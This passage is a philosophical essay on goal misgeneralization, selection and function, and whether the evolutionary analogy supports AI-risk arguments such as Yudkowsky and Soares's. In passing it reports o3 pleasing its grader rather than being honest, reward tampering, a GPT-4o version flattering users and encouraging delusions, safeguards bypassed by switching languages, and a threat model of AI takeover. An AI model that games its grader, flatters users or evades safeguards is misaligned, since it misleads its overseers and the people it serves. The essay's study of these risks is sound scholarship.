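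Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how much reward the model gets. A model that exploits a badly chosen reward scores high on it, whereas a model whose goal has misgeneralized scores low. By this test, o3's trick with the timer, described earlier, was not goal misgeneralization. Reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward, is harder to classify. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. When a system tampers, its recorded reward is high, but its reward under the formula its developers wrote may be low, so the classification depends on which of these counts as *R*.

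The closest counterpart to moving the coin is a 2026 experiment in which Højmark and colleagues gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about their grader. Pleasing the grader and being honest usually earn the same reward, but when the two conflicted, the late version of o3 mostly pleased the grader.

### Criteria that agree on every past case

Shah and colleagues use an example to explain why training can leave the goal undetermined. An assistant learns to book flights for a user named Alice by studying her past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice dislikes all three, so her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant has learned weights of +1, −5 and +2, as if she enjoyed expensive night flights. The top three rows of the table show one of her past choices, and the bottom two show a new choice with invented prices.

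| Flight | Score by Alice's weights | Score by the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: price 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New: price 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank the first of the three past flights highest, so Alice's choice cannot show which set is right. They rank the new flights differently, and the assistant books the one she would hate. It needs an example of her choosing between two non-stop flights, since more examples of the same kind as before would not help.

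The timing of a reward can show what training rewards even when the agent's behaviour does not. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. The agent is rewarded when the lamp turns on, and pressing the button is the only way to turn it on. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants light will both press it as often as they can. An observer can tell that the training rewards light, because the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, but still cannot tell which of the two the agent wants.

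### Selection of and selection for

Biologists face the first half of this problem when two traits always occur together. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. If animals with hearts replace animals without them, both pumping and thumping become more common, but it seems wrong to say that selection favoured the noise.

In 1984 Sober illustrated the difference between selection *of* and selection *for* with a children's toy. It contains balls of several sizes, and balls of the same size have the same colour. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which are green, fall through every layer of holes to the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls because they end up at the bottom, but selection *for* small balls because their size got them there. In *Fodor’s Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says more generally that there is selection of a trait if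 individuals with it have higher average fitness than those without it, and selection for the trait if having it causes them to survive and reproduce better.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection can make this distinction. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs the argument of their book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) as follows:

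1. If selection favoured pumping and not thumping, then certain statements about what would have happened must be true, for instance that pumping would have spread without the noise but the noise would not have spread without pumping.
2. Such statements can be true only if selection is an agent with something in mind, or if there are laws about which traits are selected for.
3. Selection has no mind.
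4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on circumstances.
5. So selection did not favour pumping rather than thumping.

Sober accepts the first and third steps. He replies that causes can make the statements true without a mind. A biologist could muffle one animal's heart, let another's thump without pumping, and see which animal survives. If two genes always occur together, a laboratory can disable each in turn. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves accept that a drinker can find out whether whisky or ice makes him tipsy by trying each alone, and Sober sees no reason why selection should be different.

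Sober also thinks that biology has generalizations of the required kind. For example, in any population where males outnumber females, mating is random, and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, selection will favour parents who produce daughters. He regards this as a mathematical truth, and some philosophers would not call a mathematical truth a law. If they are right, step 2 is false, because something other than a law can support the statements. If they are wrong, the generalization is a law and step 4 is false.

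Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini protested that critics had misunderstood them. In a letter that the blog Why Evolution Is True reproduced in *In the TLS, F & P-P claim an “egregious misreading”* (2010), they disowned the views that Okasha's review had ascribed to them. They denied that the theory of natural selection explains how selection could distinguish the trait that causes reproductive success from the one that merely accompanies it. They did not deny that the traits differ in this way.

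The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher answered that causation does this without any further mechanism. To say that selection favoured dark colour in moths just means that dark colour helped them survive. Fodor compared this to defining a telephone's ringer as something that calls cause to ring, which doesn't explain how a call makes it ring. But biologists can usually explain how a trait helped, and dark colour helped moths because birds hunt by sight. The explanation differs from trait to trait, so there may be no single theory of what makes traits succeed, but the facts about particular traits don't depend on one.

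What selection favoured can still be hard to discover, but that does not mean that there is no answer. Lewontin, in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books, points out that the trait a biologist has noticed may be a by-product of some other heritable difference.

The replies are convincing about hearts, but they do not identify a single target when several things cause success in sequence. In CoinRun's training levels, touching the coin caused the reward, and reaching the wall only accompanied it. But a tendency to run right also caused the reward, because it brought the agent to the coin. By Sober's definition, the training therefore selected for running right as well as for touching coins. Likewise, a liking for sweetness led our ancestors to food that kept them alive to have children, so selection favoured the liking, the eating and the surviving. Sober's distinction cannot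 settle whether to measure people against the end of this chain, as proponents of the argument from evolution do, or against earlier links, as critics do.

### Three ways to repair the comparison

Treating evolution as if it had a goal, fitness, because this summarizes what evolution does raises the same problem as the flight assistant. "Leave many descendants" and "find food, mates and allies" fit most of the ancestral record about equally well, and they lead to different behavior mainly under modern conditions. Anyone who picks fitness has therefore assumed that people have departed from the goal, which the comparison was supposed to show. The probability test used by Langosco and colleagues does not avoid this problem, because it requires prior assumptions about which goals are likely. They admit that these assumptions are hard to choose sensibly, even for artificial agents.

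Another repair is to let an observer choose the criterion. If a biologist stipulated that *R* is inclusive fitness in whatever environment people live in, a couple who carefully plan a life without children would meet the formal definition of goal misgeneralization, since they act capably and score low. If the biologist stipulated the enjoyment of sweet food instead, people would score very well. The verdict depends on the choice of criterion, so it is not a discovery about evolution. Fitness is at least a better choice than most, because small changes that raised it tended to spread. We could also score CoinRun agents by how high they jump, but nobody would say that their goal had misgeneralized if they jumped too low.

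The remaining option is to stop talking about goals and ask only whether someone who knew the selection history could have predicted the behaviour in new conditions. This works for both evolution and training. We might expect people to care about simple substitutes for fitness because fitness itself is hard to track, just as a squirrel hoards nuts without any idea of winter. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. We could therefore predict that people would keep avoiding pain and liking sweetness even where neither affects how many children they have, but we probably could not predict that they would invent sucralose.

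The question also applies to the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code in 2025. People were surprised by how these models answered questions on unrelated subjects, for which the training examples had set no score.

This repair has problems too, because a selection history often permits several predictions. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in their training favoured colour over shape, yet they chose the yellow gem 89 percent of the time. To predict this, an observer would have needed to know what such networks learn most easily, and Shah and colleagues concede that we cannot work this out in advance from the idea of goal misgeneralization. Human evolution also happened only once, so nobody can check whether people would usually turn out this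 way.

Unpredicted behaviour is surprising, but it is a failure only if somebody, such as a model's developers, wanted different behaviour.

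## Do trained networks have functions in the sense that hearts do?

Doctors say that the heart's function is to pump blood and that a heart that can't pump is malfunctioning, even though nobody designed hearts. If they are right, nature has standards of success and failure that do not depend on anyone's wishes. Natural selection may then have given organisms something like a target, and training may do the same for the parts of a neural network.

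### What the heart is for

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is their function. Butlin (2022) recalls a well-known counterexample by Christopher Boorse in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. A hose leaks gas, and the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. Poisoning people explains why the leak is still there, but it is not the leak's function.

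Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied functions more closely to a history of selection. On their account, a trait's function is whatever its earlier versions did that led selection to retain it. This is the selected-effect account. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives three reasons to accept it:

- It separates functions from lucky accidents. A nose holds up glasses, but that is not why people have noses.
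- It makes functions explanatory. If the function of a zebra's stripes is to deter biting flies, we know why zebras have stripes.
- It allows for malfunction. A broken arm keeps its function because the function depends on the arm's history and not on what the arm can do today.

Robert Cummins offered a different account in 1975, in which a part's function is its contribution to some ability of a larger system that we want to explain. The heart's function is to pump if we want to explain circulation, but its noise also has a function if we want to explain how a doctor diagnoses a patient. This account suits researchers who study neural networks, because they can work out what a group of units contributes without knowing how training produced it. But it has trouble with malfunction, because a part that stops making its contribution no longer has that function.

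Artifacts get their functions from their makers' intentions. The first smoke alarm of a new type is supposed to detect smoke even if it never works and has no ancestors. Garson does not mean his theory to cover such cases. A trained network is an artifact, so it has functions in this sense. It is less clear whether its parts also get functions from training.

### Synapses, rocks and parameters

Selected-effect theorists usually had in mind things that reproduce, a restriction Garson considers arbitrary. His main example is the competition between synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Within months, most cells in the kittens' visual cortex responded only to the other eye, and this did not change after sight was restored. If the connections had withered from disuse, depriving both eyes should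 have had the same effect on both eyes' connections. But in kittens deprived of sight in both eyes, as many cells as usual responded to both. The active connections must therefore have driven out the idle ones in the kittens deprived in one eye.

Synapses do not reproduce, but those that survive do so because they carried visual information. Garson therefore defines a trait's function as the activity that helped it to be reproduced or retained over alternatives in a population.

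Critics object that this gives functions to rocks, since hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones. Garson replies that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's survival does not affect another's. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. In response, Garson borrows a measure from John Matthewson:

linkage = pairs that affect each other's survival ÷ all possible pairs

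If ten rocks lie in a triangular pile, 18 of the 45 pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. When nerve endings compete for a single muscle fibre, each one affects every other, so the linkage is 1. Garson admits that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary and suggests that being a population may be a matter of degree.

Gradient descent does not fit this definition well. When *w* moves from 1 to 1.8 in the one-parameter model from the first section, the program adopts the new value before it has had any effects. There is only one network, and the program has not tried both values and kept the better one. Hebb's rule describes a similar process in the brain, in which the connection between two neurons becomes stronger if one often activates the other. Garson holds that this process alone creates no new functions because it involves no selection. His view also counts against the idea that gradient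 descent creates functions.

Butlin thinks training creates functions, because it preserves combinations of parameters that have the right effects and modifies those that do not. He discusses AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures. If a pattern of activity in AlexNet occurs when the picture shows a panda and leads to the label "panda", training tends to keep the parameters responsible, so the pattern persists partly because of its effect.

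Butlin draws on Nicholas Shea, who gave up on finding a single process behind all functions. Shea instead lists several processes that can stabilize a behaviour because of its effects, including natural selection and learning from feedback, and calls the resulting functions task functions. Erosion is not on the list, so rocks have no functions on his account. Shea includes learning because, like selection, it produces complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes.

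Garson's requirement of competition has an awkward consequence, even if a list may seem less principled than a definition. In the mutation experiment by Whitelam and colleagues described earlier, each mutant competed with the old network for one place, which looks like selection even by Garson's standard. Yet the average result was almost the same network that gradient descent produced. If Garson is right about competition, parts of the mutated network could have functions while nearly identical parts of the network trained by gradient descent had none.

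The case for functions is stronger when developers train a language model with rewards. Garson accepts that trial-and-error learning creates functions, as when an animal learns to pull a lever for food. GRPO, described earlier, also involves competition. It measures each answer against its group's average, so every answer's reward affects every other answer's advantage, which makes their linkage 1.

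### Functions without goals

A heart has a function but pursues no goal, and Butlin says the same of AlexNet. He contrasts it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games in 2015. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on the next picture, whereas DQN's moves affect what appears on the screen afterwards. DQN's learning rule takes this into account by adjusting the estimated value of each move in the direction of

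error = reward + discount × value of the best next move − old value of this move

Suppose opening a door earns no points but leads to a room where the best move is worth 10. If the discount is 0.9 and the program has so far valued opening the door at 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The program therefore raises its estimate and learns to open the door for the sake of later points. Butlin holds that a system has goals if the way it learned its behaviour was sensitive to such later benefits.

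By this test, models trained only to predict text have no goals, because their predictions during training do not change the text they see next. Models that learn from rewards to carry out long tasks are much closer to DQN. But a network that only learned to copy DQN's moves would have no goals, even if it played identically. Butlin's concept of a goal therefore differs from Hubinger and colleagues' concept of a learned goal, which depends on a criterion inside the system and not on how the system came about.

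### The frog and the copy

Some philosophers also use functions to explain how a brain state can be about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories hold that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions. In the simplest version, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. This approach, called teleosemantics, allows for representations to be wrong. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if the signal in its brain has the function of tracking flies.

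However, the things the frog's ancestors caught could each be described as a fly, as food, or as a small dark moving object. The table shows what follows from each description.

| If the signal represents | Snapping at a lead pellet | Snapping at a poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Mistake | Correct |
| Food | Mistake | Mistake |
| A small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct |

Millikan says the frog's signal represents food, because the frog's digestion can use the signal only if it leads to food. Neander says it represents a small dark moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system can detect. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* raises the same problem for certain neurons that may represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, and notes that people may disagree about the answer but are reluctant to accept that there is none. The history of selection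 alone does not settle whether Millikan or Neander is right, just as the original CoinRun levels could not show whether an agent was pursuing the coin or the wall.

The selected-effect account also has strange consequences for things without a history. If a perfect replica of a living adult formed by chance in a swamp, its heart would pump, but pumping would not be its function, because no earlier heart's pumping would explain why it is there. On a strict version of teleosemantics, the replica's thoughts would not be about anything either. Butlin similarly accepts that the replica would not immediately be an agent.

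If a random number generator happened to produce the same parameters as a trained network, the result would be a swamp network. It would answer every question exactly as the original does, but its parts would have no selected functions. An ordinary copy is different because its parameters come from a network with a training history. Since two networks can behave identically when only one has selected functions, there is good reason not to use these functions to predict what a network will do. They can explain why a part is there and what would count as its malfunction.

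### Are a language model's states about the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply teleosemantics to language models. They ask whether the internal states of a model trained only on text can be about dogs or rainstorms, or only about other words. For a state to be about something in the world, they require it to carry information about that thing and to have a history of selection for carrying it. They don't think a similar structure is enough, because such matches are too easy to find. GPT-3, for example, arranges colour words much as colours themselves are arranged.

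In a blog post on the final version of the paper, published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because its writers live in the world, and people likewise know about quarks only through instruments and books. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, states that help it do so persist because of the information they carry. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that training a model to predict text is sometimes enough. Models trained to predict legal moves in a board game develop states that track the board position and affect their predictions. The argument doesn't require the model to have a mind, and its states may represent things "alien" to human concepts.

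*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also describes a promising way to base a standard of success on training. In this approach, which draws on Shea's work, a behaviour succeeds if it produces the kind of outcome that helped create or reinforce the tendency to behave that way. The standard can change between stages of training. For a model that has only learned to predict text, repeating the myth about the Great Wall of China can be a success, because people often wrote it. If developers then reward accuracy, the same answer becomes a mistake.

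Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, grants that training involves selection but argues that it selects for acceptable language. Frogs went hungry when their signals for flies misfired, whereas a language model never encounters the flies or fires it describes. Even raters who reward accuracy are comparing its text with their own beliefs, so any contact with the world is the raters' and not the model's. Cojocariu imagines settlers taking a model trained on Earth to Mars, where it still recommends stepping outside for fresh air.

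The Mars example is less damaging than it seems. A frog in a laboratory full of pellets would also keep snapping, and according to teleosemantics, its signal would be mistaken but would still represent something. The point about raters is stronger, because if they all share a false belief, training will keep whatever helps the model agree with them. But this point hardly applies when a computer runs the model's code, since the reward then depends on what the code does. There may therefore be a better case that a model's states are about programs than that they are about fires.

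### Two standards for one network

If training does create functions, a part of a network can be judged by what training retained it for or by what its makers intended. These standards can conflict, as in the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. If training strengthened its tendency to flatter because users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up, then the tendency's function is to win approval. It works properly even when it wins approval by encouraging a user's delusion, although the same answer is a fault by OpenAI's standard.

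Wild organisms have only the first standard, while farm animals also have breeders who want things from them. The first standard concerns particular effects of an organism's parts. A heart is for pumping blood and a kidney is for filtering it. Both organs helped our ancestors reproduce, but if we said that each was for raising fitness, we could not tell their functions apart or say what was wrong with a patient.

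A person without children may have a heart and kidneys that work perfectly. Contraception prevents sperm from performing their function of fertilizing eggs, but nearly all sperm fail to do this anyway, and we do not call them defective. So under the selected-effect account, the parts of a person have many standards to meet, but none requires the person to maximize fitness. The parts of a network may have equally specific functions, such as recognizing pandas. But its developers also have a purpose for the whole network, and the network can fail to serve that purpose even when every part does what training retained it for.

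## Does the argument from evolution to AI need evolution to have a goal?

If natural selection sets no standard for a whole person, a couple without children has not failed at a task that evolution gave them. This looks fatal to an argument that treats human beings as evolution's failure. Whether it is depends on how much the argument's defenders want to prove. They use the human case to support three claims of increasing strength:

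- **It can happen.** Selection by some criterion can produce agents who do not pursue that criterion.
- **We should expect it.** Agents produced this way will usually pursue something else.
- **We should expect it to end badly.** What they pursue will differ so much that their makers lose what they care about.

### It can happen

This claim needs only one clear case and a criterion, which can change over time. What raised fitness kept changing during human evolution, but people in both ancient and modern environments have generally made decisions without estimating the effect on their fitness. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks readers whether they would give up their enjoyment of what they see for the sake of fitness, and whether they are counting future offspring when they hesitate. The essay concedes that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, because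 evolution would probably have made it already. This concession doesn't show that people who hesitate are counting offspring.

Even one of the argument's harshest critics grants this much. But the point hardly needs evolution, because the CoinRun agents ignored the coin even though engineers had written down the reward. The human case also answers the objection that such agents are too simple to understand what training rewards. People who have read about inclusive fitness understand what evolution selects for, and most live as they did before.

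### A breeder who likes light moths

The critic who used the peppered moth in the first section says human evolution gives us no reason to expect the same from AI. He imagines owning 100 moths and breeding them to be lighter. Each moth carries two copies of a colour gene, and 60 percent of all the copies are the light version.

| Moths | Number | Share he lets breed | Breeders |
|---|---|---|---|
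| Two light copies | 36 | All | 36 |
| One of each | 48 | Three quarters | 36 |
| Two dark copies | 16 | Half | 8 |

If each breeder passes on 100 copies, the original 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark ones become 2,600, so the light version has a fitness of 45 and the dark version 32.5. Light copies now make up 67.5 percent of the total. If the moths mate at random and he keeps the same rule, average fitness rises from 40 to about 41.9 in the next generation.

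The critic thinks it would be strange to say that he was optimizing the moths for fitness. He wanted light moths, and the fitness values measure how strongly he favoured them. Suppose he then reverses the rule, so that all the dark moths breed but only half the light ones do. Average fitness drops to about 33, then starts climbing again and reaches about 35 a generation later. Average fitness rises under both rules, although they favour opposite colours.

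The arithmetic of selection stays the same if birds determine which moths breed. The critic therefore describes natural selection as favouring one trait after another, and says we should compare people with the traits it favoured. For example, it favoured people who cared about their children, and most parents still do.

He also disputes the example of contraception. Foragers had other ways to limit their families, including infanticide. He cites anthropological reports that the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births recorded among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, want fewer of them than farmers, who can put them to work. People may always have weighed children against other things, and modern life may only have shifted the balance. (One opponent objects that infanticide is a poor substitute for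 contraception because pregnancy is dangerous and costly, which helps explain why birth rates fall when contraception arrives.)

Unlike nature, AI developers can keep one criterion throughout training and need not mix it with competing desires. The critic concludes that, if the comparison shows anything, an AI system trained on human values might hold to them better than people hold to what selection favoured. He considers this weak evidence and advises caution about all such analogies.

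### What his opponents answer

One reply is that a breeder picks a colour and then decides which moths reproduce, whereas in nature soot and birds determine which moths survive, and the favoured colour follows from that. Dark wings spread because they helped moths survive, and light wings later spread for the same reason. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to what selection favoured than either colour is. This is a good correction, because "one trait after another" makes the changes sound arbitrary. But fitness is still not a fixed score, since what counts as surviving well depends on rivals, crowding and much else.

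The same opponent points out that targets also shift in reinforcement learning (training by reward), for example when other players learn to defend against a Go program's tactic. The moth critic answers that the program's goal is still to win. He compares evolution to rewarding a Go program for winning and then for losing, because selection can favour bacteria that make a toxin and later favour those that don't. His opponent's argument is stronger. Making a toxin is a means of leaving descendants, just as a tactic is a means of winning, so the criterion for selection isn't reversed when the toxin stops being useful.

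Another reply is a stronger objection to the critic's conclusion. Selection favours long fur in a cold place and short fur in a warm one. We could equally say that it favours one rule, "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm". If we extended this rule to every possible environment, it would amount to fitness itself. But animals keep only the parts of the rule that they use, because unused adaptations decay, and a brain that could work out the best response to everything would need too much energy and make too many mistakes. Selecting for fitness in a particular environment is therefore the same as selecting for whatever traits match it there within these limits on energy and error, and evolution had no purer way to do it.

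Developers who reward an AI system for acting on human values face the same difficulty. Training will favour the simplest mechanism that matches those values on the training cases, even if the criterion for reward never changes. For example, the flight-booking assistant described earlier learned the wrong preferences from a user whose preferences stayed the same.

The last reply is that some drives leave behaviour open. A drive to breathe more or less specifies what to do, but curiosity, altruism and the fear of death do not. For nearly all of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, yet people eventually eradicated smallpox without evolving a new desire to do so. An AI system could likewise keep the same drives and do things that nobody saw in training, whatever the training target was. The moth critic answers that our ancestors hated disease too and would have cheered the doctors. If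 an AI system's drives carried over to new situations in such recognizable ways, its makers might be pleased, but this is reassuring only if those drives resemble ours to begin with.

### Is the human case a failure?

The debate led the moth critic to distinguish a weak version of the argument, which he accepts, from a strong version, which he rejects. In the weak version, a behaviour persists even when it stops having the effects for which selection favoured it, so we can't assume that a trained system will keep serving its developers' goal in very different conditions. In the strong version, humans have completely abandoned what selection optimized them for, so we have strong reason to expect AI systems to depart from their training beyond recognition. He objects that this assumes selection had a single coherent target and that humans have departed from it almost totally. The opponent who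 raised the Go example replied that the weak version is the whole argument and is sufficient.

The weak version removes a reason for confidence, but it can't be used to predict how often trained systems will fail to learn the intended goal. To estimate that from human evolution, we would have to count human evolution as a success or a failure, and that depends on which target we choose for it.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts human evolution as a success because intelligence enormously increased the number of copies of human genes. It argues that if intelligence commonly made species stop reproducing, we would expect to find traces of intelligent dinosaurs that died out. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* disputes that humans are a success, and says the first paper's estimate makes them more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. Other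 defenders of the argument from evolution to AI point to sperm banks. A man who wanted as many children as possible could have hundreds by donating, with little effort or expense, but hardly any man tries.

These verdicts use different measures, one for the species and one for its members. The measure for the species is itself ambiguous, because evolution so far fits two targets, "more copies of DNA molecules" and "more copies of the same information in any medium". If people one day replaced their bodies with computer simulations, they might score zero on the first target and very well on the second.

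The book's own example, sucralose, can also be read as a success or a failure, depending on what we take evolution's goal to be. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* notes that a taste for sugar makes many people in rich countries obese, which harms their health and fertility. Replacing sugar with sucralose therefore brings us closer to evolution's goal if that goal was reproduction, and takes us further from it only if the goal was eating energy-rich food.

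The claim that we should *expect* trained systems to pursue something other than their training objective does need evolution to have a target, if the evidence is that humans missed it. The claim would also rest on a single case, which differs from AI training in ways unrelated to targets. One critic doubts that any genome could make every adult reliably pursue a goal as abstract as fitness. If none could, evolution's failure to find such a genome tells us little about training a network directly.

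*IABIED Book Review* (2026), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes critics who prefer to compare AI training with what a person learns in a lifetime, since both change the connections that produce behaviour. The reviewer still sees a likeness between evolution and training with a reward model. Developers first settle what will be rewarded and then train the model on that, much as evolution settled what brains find rewarding before each person started learning. But the likeness is loose, because developers fit the reward model to people's judgements, and evolution had no judgements to copy.

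### Must it end badly?

Yudkowsky and Soares need the strongest of the three claims. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, they argue that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, and that companies will struggle to control what it wants, just as evolution left humans craving ice cream and Doritos.

The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, objected that evolution was not trying to produce beings that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He added that developers can test a system in many environments, including ones designed to make it fail. They can also shape its behaviour in more detail than evolution could, partly inspect its workings, and train it not to seek power.

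A defender of the book answers that MacAskill overstates what the evolutionary analogy is meant to show. On this reading, the analogy supports only the claim that, within a single training run, the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The book then adds that developers will have trouble finding and fixing the complications, some of which may appear only after the system has reflected on its own aims or built other AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if all the complications showed up early and had easy solutions, their only warning would be that everyone dies if a fool builds such a system.

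Other readers doubted that the book separates a single run so neatly from the rest of development. But the defender's reading makes the argument more coherent, and it deals with the objection that evolution was not trying, because the complicated link can exist whether or not anyone is trying. On this reading, though, the forecast of disaster depends mostly on claims about finding and fixing faults. Human evolution is no evidence for those claims, because nobody tested our ancestors against a goal and corrected them.

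*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise uses evolution only to illustrate that the link between the training target and a much smarter mind's goals is "complex and contingent by default". It illustrates the danger itself with a different comparison, in which a ruler gives a general one new soldier a day, thinking that such slow growth rules out a coup. However slowly the army grows, testing the general while he is too weak to succeed may not show what he will do once he is strong enough. MacAskill replied that this does not justify near-certainty. He gave 1 to 40 percent as an example of a high but not extremely high risk of AI takeover, and asked how anyone could be so confident that all present safety work, even with help from AI, will be insufficient.

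One writer thinks evolution's lack of a target should make us more worried about AI. On this view, people behave reasonably well because cooperation and empathy outcompeted pure selfishness over millions of years. AI systems trained on explicit objectives have not undergone such selection. This is a fair warning against assuming that intelligence brings decency. But natural selection also produced parasites such as cuckoos and liver flukes, and language models learn from text written by people, who are themselves products of evolution. The worry also concerns what selection happened to favour in our ancestors, so it would be just as strong if evolution had had a target.

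### The argument without goals

We can restate the argument without saying that evolution, or a training program, has a goal:

1. Selection and training retain mechanisms that worked in the conditions that occurred.
2. Several different mechanisms would have worked about equally well in those conditions.
3. These mechanisms can produce different behaviour in new conditions.
4. So past success alone does not tell us what a system will do in new conditions.

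The same problem arises in fitting a curve to data. Suppose we know three points, at which *x* and *y* are both 1, both 2 and both 3. The line *y* = *x* passes through all of them, but so does every curve of the form

*y* = *x* + *k*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

because the added term is zero at each known point. When *x* is 4, the formula gives *y* = 4 + 6*k*. This is 4 if *k* is 0, 10 if *k* is 1, and −2 if *k* is −1. The three points cannot tell us which value to expect.

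This version applies to people, CoinRun agents and language models without requiring anyone to decide what evolution was for. It is also compatible with the moth critic's observation that conditions kept changing. Varied conditions rule out mechanisms that work in only one setting, as randomly placed coins did in CoinRun, but they don't determine how the remaining mechanisms behave in settings that never occurred.

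The new behaviour still counts as a failure only if somebody wanted something else. The restatement also does not imply that surprises will be common or harmful, since a mechanism that training left undetermined may do what the developers hoped.

Some defenders try to recover the pessimistic forecast by arguing that very few possible goals are good for people, so a system will almost certainly end up with a bad one. *IABIED Book Review* compares this to predicting that a lottery ticket will lose. It also reports a reply from critics: the same counting would imply that large neural networks hardly ever work on new data, since almost all the curves through a set of points predict new points badly, yet the networks usually do work. Training tends to favour simple mechanisms rather than drawing one at random. This helps if the intended behaviour is the simplest that fits, like the line *y* =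 *x*, but not if a substitute is simpler, as avoiding pain is simpler than calculating fitness. The counting argument therefore fails as it stands, but the reply does not show that training will find the goal that developers intended.

We need evidence about trained systems to learn how often they go wrong. The critic who grants only the weakest claim compares the argument from evolution to forecasting one war's casualties from the average of all past wars. The average may be a reasonable start if we know nothing else, but almost any information about the war itself is more useful.

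*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a version of the argument that relies on such information and doesn't explicitly appeal to evolution. It starts by claiming that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives, which balance one another in training. It then claims that current AI systems show signs of such drives, and that companies' repairs hide the problems without removing their causes. It gives the example of safeguards that stop working when a user switches to Portuguese.

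Researchers can test the claims about current systems and repairs, and the results so far are mixed. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code changed its answers on unrelated subjects. But some repairs by automated researchers also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had not seen, which is hard to reconcile with the view that repairs only hide faults. Critics quoted in *IABIED Book Review* add that the strange behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite is "distinctly human, not alien". They may be right about where it comes from, but people would still have reason to fear a powerful system with some human drives.
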